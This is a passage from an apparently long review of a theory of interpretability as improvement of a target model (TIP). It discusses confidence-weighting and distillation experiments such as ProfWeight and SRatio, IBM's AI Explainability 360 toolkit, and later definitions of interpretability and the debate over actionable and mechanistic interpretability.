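The smallest network did seven points worse with distillation than when trained without a teacher, a δ of 1.27. Distillation usually helps image classifiers, so such a large drop suggests a problem with the setup.

The teacher trained on 30,000 images and the students on a different 20,000. The teacher's top label was wrong for 15.5% of those 20,000 images. The distilled students learned these mistakes because they trained only on the teacher's probabilities, while the weighted students trained on the true labels.

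The distillation temperature of 0.5 was also unusual. Values below 1 sharpen the teacher's probabilities instead of softening them, which removes some of the information that distillation is meant to pass on. The temperature was chosen using only 500 validation images, from a list that jumped from 0.5 to 3. For the nine-block network, test accuracy was 77.2% at 0.5, 68.0% at 10.5 and 75.1% at 40.5. This erratic pattern suggests that the distilled students' training was poorly tuned. The experiment shows that weighting can work where this form of distillation fails, but not that weighting is better in general.

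Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, working outside IBM, tested a close relative of confidence weighting in *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018) and found the opposite ranking. They asked whether distillation might do little more than weight the training examples. For the correct class, distillation's training signal resembles ordinary training with each example scaled by the teacher's confidence. To isolate this effect, they trained students on the true labels and weighted each image by the teacher's highest probability. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and gave each student the same design as its teacher.

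Weighting reduced the error of the two smallest networks from 18.25% to 17.84% and from 17.69% to 17.42%. It left the next network's error unchanged at 17.16% and raised the largest one's from 16.87% to 17.12%. The paper reports three improvements, but its figures show two. Distillation reduced all four errors by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points.

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and added a control. They shuffled the weights among the images in each batch, so that an image's weight was unrelated to the teacher's confidence in it. A student with eight layers scored 86.86% without a teacher, 87.03% with the real weights, 87.41% with shuffled weights and 88.48% with distillation. The order was the same for a six-layer student. Gu and his coauthors concluded that the gain did not come from the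 teacher's confidence, and that uneven weights of any kind may make training easier.

These tests put confidence weighting at a disadvantage. They used the teacher's highest probability instead of its probability for the true label, and the two differ when the teacher gets an example wrong. If a teacher gives the unusual seven a 90% chance of being a one and a 10% chance of being a seven, confidence weighting assigns it 0.10, while this variant assigns it 0.90. Furlanello and colleagues also note that their teachers generally labeled all the training images correctly, so the weights probably varied little. Even so, the ProfWeight comparisons would be more convincing with shuffled weights as a control. Shuffling gained about half a point in the experiment by Gu and colleagues, so it probably could not explain a gain of three points on CIFAR-10 or thirteen on the etching data.

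### SRatio

ConfWeight assigns an example the same weight whichever simple model is going to learn from it. Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss (2020), in *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know*, made the weight depend on the student too. Their method, SRatio, which they first posted in 2019, uses

weight = teacher's average confidence ÷ simple model's confidence,

where both refer to the true label. If the ratio exceeds a cap, the weight becomes zero.

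Suppose the cap is 5 and the teacher's averages for the three sevens are again 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. If the simple model's confidence is 0.90 for the neat seven, 0.35 for the slanted seven and 0.05 for the last seven, the ratios are 1, 2 and 8. The first two ratios become the images' weights, and the third image is dropped because its ratio exceeds the cap. Training therefore concentrates on examples that are easy for the teacher and harder, but not too hard, for the simple model. The cap creates an abrupt jump, since a ratio of 4.9 gives an example great influence and a ratio of 5.1 gives it none. In the experiments, fewer than 1% of training examples exceeded the cap.

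*TIP*'s central idea was that the value of information depends on who receives it. SRatio applies this idea in its weights (the paper also uses the letter δ, but for something unrelated). The method also works with teachers other than neural networks. For an ensemble of 100 trees, groups of 10, 20, 30 trees and so on replace the probes.

The theory does little to support this particular ratio. A lemma bounds the simple model's ordinary loss by its weighted loss plus some extra terms. But the lemma raises weights below 1 to 1 and lowers those above the cap to the cap, whereas the algorithm leaves weights below 1 unchanged and sets those above the cap to zero. The last seven would have a weight of 5 in the lemma and 0 in the algorithm. The bound also holds for any weights of at least 1, however they are chosen, because multiplying a non-negative loss by such a number cannot reduce it.

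The experiments are stronger evidence. Dhurandhar and colleagues used six small public datasets, two teachers (boosted trees and a random forest) and two simple models (a decision tree and a linear classifier), for a total of 24 combinations. By their count, SRatio was the outright best method in 14 and tied for best in the other 10. Dividing the simple model's error with SRatio by its error without it gives a median δ of about 0.94. The lowest δ, 0.78, is for a decision tree on radar data, where the error fell from 10.95% to 8.57%. In several of the ties, no method helped. On the ovarian cancer data, for example, the linear classifier had an error of 1.56% with or without a teacher and was already more accurate than both teachers.

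In the same table, *TIP*'s own method, ConfWeight, reduced the simple model's error in 13 of the 24 combinations, left it unchanged in 7 and increased it in 4. In the worst case, a decision tree on heart-disease data, the error rose from 23.88% to 25.55%, a δ of 1.07.

On CIFAR-10, SRatio brought the smallest network's accuracy to 77.23%, compared with 76.56% for ProfWeight's averaged weights. The SRatio paper leaves out the result for ProfWeight's learned weights, which had reached 77.52% on the same network.

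All these methods transfer information in a single step. A 2021 extension passes it through a chain of intermediate models, made by removing layers or trees from the complex model. Only the last model in the chain has to be readable. The intermediate steps do not always help. For example, when a straight line is fitted to the predictions of a fifth-degree polynomial, fitting a cubic in between gives exactly the same line if every fit uses ordinary least squares on the same points. In a simulation where the line was instead fitted with a loss that discounts outliers, the intermediate step more than halved the line's squared error. But fitting the line by minimizing squared error would have avoided most of that error.

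### ProfWeight in IBM's toolkit

In 2019, IBM included ProfWeight in AI Explainability 360, an open-source collection of methods for explaining models and data. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) describe the toolkit in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* and sort its methods by the kind of explanation they give. They class ProfWeight as a surrogate method, which approximates a complex model with a second, readable one. For example, they call ProfWeight "a natural choice" for a bank executive who wants to know whether a loan model generally relies on sensible factors.

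This classification is doubtful. ProfWeight trains the simple model on the true labels and uses the complex model only to weight the examples, so it doesn't reward agreement between the two. In the etching experiment, the tree was 87.3% accurate and the network 91.2%, which means they disagreed on at least 3.9% of the wafers and possibly on as many as 21.5%. The executive would be reading a good loan model, but perhaps not the one the bank uses. Training a rule-based model on the complex model's predictions, an alternative that Arya and colleagues mention, fits the purpose better. The toolkit also includes two measures of explanation quality, faithfulness and monotonicity, but not δ.

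In the etching plant this distinction mattered less, because the engineer wanted to improve the process and did not need to understand the network. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the improved tree pointed to certain pressures, certain acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. The engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. Without the yield before the change, nobody can calculate a δ for the engineer. It is also unclear whether the original tree, which had an accuracy of 74.3%, would have pointed to the same factors.

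The IBM team behind the toolkit also built a simple model that did well without a teacher. They entered it in FICO's competition on home-loan data, and it had two rules of three conditions each. Its accuracy was 72%, about the same as the 71.6% that *TIP* reports for a decision tree with confidence weighting on FICO's data, though the test sets may have differed. The entry won first place in FICO's evaluation. FICO showed explanations to data scientists, asked them to predict the model's output, and scored their accuracy and speed. *TIP* describes this evaluation as a close match for its own definition of interpretability, although the evaluation did not test whether the data scientists could predict who would repay a loan.

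## Other accounts of interpretability, 2018 to 2026

### Reception

TIP seems to have drawn little response outside its authors' later papers. Other researchers kept proposing definitions of interpretability, and some arrived at similar ideas, but they apparently neither built on TIP nor argued against it.

In their survey *Machine Learning Interpretability*, Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019) wrote that "There is no mathematical definition of interpretability", although Dhurandhar and colleagues had proposed one two years earlier. They may have meant that researchers had not agreed on one. They considered interpretability too subjective, and too dependent on the field of application, for a general definition. Dhurandhar and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem in TIP by letting the user choose the target model, the distribution and the measure of error.

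Later authors also left TIP out. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, cites twelve works that define interpretability, and TIP is not among them. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) do not cite it in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, although they complain that existing definitions don't help anyone design a model, and Barbiero works at IBM Research. One likely reason is that Dhurandhar and his coauthors made little use of the definition in their later papers.

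### Definitions relative to a user or another model

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, compare two information-processing systems, A and B, which could be a person and a neural network. B is δ-interpretable by A on an example x if their outputs nearly match:

distance(A(x), B(x)) < δ.

The share of examples on which this holds is the degree to which B is interpretable by A. (This δ is a tolerance and has nothing to do with TIP's ratio of errors.)

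By this definition, any accurate digit classifier is interpretable by anyone who can read digits, no matter how it works. Pan and Zhang therefore add a stricter version for systems whose intermediate steps are visible. It requires each step of B to nearly match a step of A, in the same order, though A may take other steps in between. A network that recognises a 4 by finding an angled stroke and then a vertical line across it would qualify if a person did the same.

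Pan and Zhang admit that nobody can write down all the ways people recognise a 4. Their training method therefore shows a user what each neuron responds to, keeps the neurons that the user finds meaningful, and retrains the rest, one layer at a time. This checks whether the user can recognise the parts of the model but not whether the user reasons in the same steps, so the method falls some way short of the definition.

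Barbiero and his coauthors also define interpretability as agreement, but they allow the model and the user to use different terms. A model is interpretable to a user if translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same result as translating its input and having the user work out the answer. Suppose a model receives the code (0, 0) for a picture of a digit and returns 1, which translates as "even". The input translates as "not a one, not red", from which the user also concludes that the digit is even, so the two results match.

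Nobody could check this for every possible input, since even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ versions. (Barbiero and colleagues say this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is a large overstatement.) Barbiero and colleagues propose comparing the model and the user on a much smaller set of concepts, such as "red" or "round", that carry the information the task needs.

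Both definitions are relative to a user, as TIP's is, but they measure agreement instead of improvement. A model's answers can improve a user's only if the two disagree on some cases, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a doctor and a diagnostic model already give the same answer for every patient, the model is completely interpretable to the doctor in Barbiero's sense. But the doctor can't learn anything from its answers, so a procedure that passes them on has a δ of 1.

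Yilun Xu and colleagues came closer to TIP in 2020 with their theory of usable information. It measures how much an input helps a restricted class of models, such as linear ones, to predict an outcome:

usable information = lowest expected loss without the input − lowest expected loss with it.

Each term is the lowest loss that any model in the class could achieve, and the loss is larger when a model gives the true outcome a low probability. In ordinary information theory, processing data can never add information about the outcome, but it can add usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains everything in the original, but a linear model can't use it until someone decrypts it. The same idea explains how a simple model might gain from a complex model trained on the same data.

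The theory of usable information also avoids δ's dependence on how well the target model was initially trained, because the best achievable loss doesn't depend on how carefully anyone trains a model, although estimates of it do. But usable information doesn't fully describe what TIP's procedures do, because it requires the model to receive the input when it predicts. A lasso model trained with confidence weights predicts new examples without using the complex model.

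Danish Pruthi and colleagues, including Lipton, used student models to test explanations. A teacher model classifies texts, and a student model learns to predict the teacher's outputs. Some students also receive explanations during training, such as marks on the words that mattered most to the teacher. No student receives them at test time, so an explanation can't give the answer away. An explanation method scores well if students trained with its explanations predict the teacher's outputs more accurately than students trained without any. In tests on text classification and question answering, the differences between methods were fairly consistent across kinds of student.

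This score is close to δ with "error" defined as disagreement with the teacher. TIP's formula allows that definition, as its score for LIME shows, but Dhurandhar and colleagues defend δ mainly as a measure of improvement at the task.

Getting better at predicting a model can be very different from getting better at the task. Suppose a bank's model rejects everyone from one postcode for no good reason. A loan officer gets 30 of 100 test cases wrong and correctly predicts the model's decision in 70. After an explanation reveals the postcode rule, the officer can predict the model in 80 cases, but sees that the rule is useless and decides every case as before, so δ on the task is 1. Suppose instead that a procedure uses the model's confidence scores to pick out instructive past cases. After studying them, the officer gets only 20 cases wrong, for a δ of 0.67, but still knows nothing about the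 postcode rule. An auditor would want the explanation, while a manager who trains loan officers would want the instructive cases.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) separate these concerns in *Interpretable machine learning*. They judge interpretations by predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the world), descriptive accuracy (how well the interpretation fits the model) and relevancy to a human audience. In their terms, δ is an attempt to measure relevancy, extended to non-human audiences. It doesn't measure descriptive accuracy unless the user chooses an error that does. *TIP*'s first defence of its definition, that an interpretation has to be relevant to somebody's task, fits this reading.

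### Interpretability as a readable model

A more common view is that a model is interpretable if a person can follow how it works. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made an influential case for this view in 2019, arguing that people who make high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of explaining models they can't follow. Her core argument, which Leblanc quotes, is that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about it somewhere.

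Even a correct explanation may reveal little. Leblanc repeats an analogy by Rudin and her coauthors in which an estate agent tells a buyer that the roof and the backyard determined the price of a house, but not how they affected it. An interpretable agent would go through the calculation, perhaps by comparing the roof and backyard with those of similar houses.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability as structural transparency, the ability to understand or approximate how a model reaches its output. They distinguish it from "explainability", their term for connecting the model to existing scientific knowledge, and from the model's quality. They point out that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1.

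Their example is awkward for TIP. Suppose a program predicts gravitational forces using Newton's law with the gravitational constant set to 1, and somebody corrects the constant. The error falls almost to zero, and the model is still Newton's law. By the general definition of 2018, the correction is therefore an excellent interpretation, with a δ near 0, even though it doesn't help anyone understand the law better.

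A readable structure can also reveal things that a test set cannot. Newton's formula divides by the square of the distance, so a physicist can see that it will give absurd results as the distance approaches zero, even if the test data contain no such case. This weakens *TIP*'s analogy with a parent who can judge a student's understanding only by performance, because an engineer can read a short formula or a small decision tree directly.

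A defender of this view can argue against TIP that a better student model need not reveal how its teacher works. For example, ProfWeight improved the etching plant's decision tree without making the neural network that taught it any easier to understand.

TIP can be defended well against Rudin's objection when the improved model replaces the complex one. If the plant uses the tree, the tree makes the predictions and an engineer can inspect it, so it doesn't matter whether the tree describes the network. This is close to what Rudin recommends. If the network stays in use and the tree is used only to explain it, her objection applies in full.

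TIP's procedures also address the practical problem that readable models are often harder to train well. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) explains the source of this problem in general terms by treating interpretability as a constraint that picks out a subset of a hypothesis class, such as the decision trees below a certain depth. A learner restricted to this subset may lose some accuracy. Procedures such as confidence weighting are meant to recover some of it without leaving the subset.

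Leblanc, without referring to TIP, similarly suggests using SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it, to decide which features a readable model should drop. Gambhir and her coauthors mention that physicists at the Large Hadron Collider distill opaque classifiers into fast, interpretable ones for the system that selects which collisions to record. In both cases δ could measure how much the procedure helped the simpler model. But the simpler model is readable because somebody chose a readable class of models, and a low δ doesn't make it more readable.

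A problem with defining interpretability as readability is that there is no agreed way to measure it. Gambhir and colleagues concede that the user decides what counts as interpretable, and Leblanc calls such a judgement an opinion. *Enforcing Interpretability* avoids the problem by assuming that every classifier either is or isn't interpretable, which leaves no room for people to disagree.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, try to make readability precise while keeping it relative to a "target entity", which may be a person or another AI. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, they set three conditions:

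- The model must use each concept as the user does.
- Its output must depend only on those concepts.
- It must combine them in ways that the user can work through.

The target entity closely resembles TIP's target model, and the last condition resembles the suggestion in TIP's workshop paper that a person's hypothesis class might be limited to seven pieces of information. However, Barbiero and De Felice place their conditions on the model that somebody wants to understand, whereas TIP restricts the target that receives the information.

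Even linear models and decision trees fail by their standard, because calling these models interpretable assumes that the inputs mean something to the user. This is a fair criticism of *TIP*'s experiment on handwritten digits, where the target was a single-layer network that took raw pixels as input. It matters less in the etching plant, where an engineer already understood the inputs.

Barbiero and his coauthors also claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Their evidence comes from small language models trained on simple stories with 623 concepts. A model that predicted words from the concepts alone had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text). Adding a second channel for information outside the concepts closed most of the gap. But when they switched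 this channel off in their best model, its perplexity returned to roughly the level of the concepts-only model. Much of the accuracy therefore came from a channel that the user cannot read, so they seem to have reduced the trade-off without removing it.

### The debate over practical results

By 2025 many interpretability researchers were studying the internals of large neural networks, and some had begun to ask how this work was useful. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (May 2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues proposed judging this work by the decisions it makes possible. They call work actionable if it yields insights about an AI model that lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability, such as better performance, safety, or trust that matches the model's reliability.

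They grade work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well anyone has tested it. In their view, much of the field does poorly on both. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable. They also cite a benchmark on steering language models in which ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods.

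Orgad and her coauthors want researchers to name an audience, show a measurable effect and compare it with a baseline, much of which resembles Dhurandhar and colleagues' approach. Some of their success stories also fit TIP's definition closely. In one, researchers extracted new chess concepts from a model and human players could learn them, so the model is the teacher and a person is the target. In another, researchers estimated how much each demonstration in a robot's training data helped or harmed it, and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the data.

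In the robot example, the researchers improved the model they were analysing, whereas in TIP's narrower definition the complex model stays the same and a simpler target model improves. Orgad and her coauthors are also stricter about what counts as an insight. It has to concern an AI model and change what somebody does, so ordinary data collection would not qualify, although it can produce a good δ under TIP's general definition.

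Orgad and colleagues argue that a successful application is evidence that an insight reflects the model's real behaviour, and they don't make faithfulness a separate requirement. Such evidence can be weak, as Gu and his coauthors showed with their shuffled weights, because a method can help for reasons unrelated to the insight behind it. Orgad and colleagues also ask for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, but these test whether a method is worth using, which it can be even if its account of the model is false.

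A related argument began in late 2025 among researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers work on real models and judge their progress by empirical feedback, even if they understand the models only in part. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a model's behaviour. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a particular computation.

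Nanda's position is the closer of the two to TIP, since both rely on measured results and neither requires a complete account of the complex model. But Nanda still wants some understanding of the complex model, whereas TIP requires none as long as the target model improves.

Gao's standard is also testable, but its tests bear directly on whether an account is true of the network, whereas δ measures improvement at a task. For example, researchers may believe they have found the circuit that a language model uses to close brackets. The circuit is sufficient if the model still closes brackets after they disable everything else, and necessary if the model stops closing them when they disable only the circuit. Both results can be expressed as numbers.

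Gao expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change. *TIP*'s experiment on handwritten digits gives some reason to take this seriously, since confidence weighting helped less with the largest teacher, and a better score with a smaller teacher did not predict that.

It is less certain whether people could use a complete account of a large model. Barbiero and colleagues (2026) examined Steerling-8B, a language model built around labeled concepts so that people can see what it relies on. They set aside its roughly 101,000 unlabeled concepts and found that its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of the 33,000 labeled ones. That is still too many for a person to inspect easily, and when they cut the number to 16, the model's predictions got worse.
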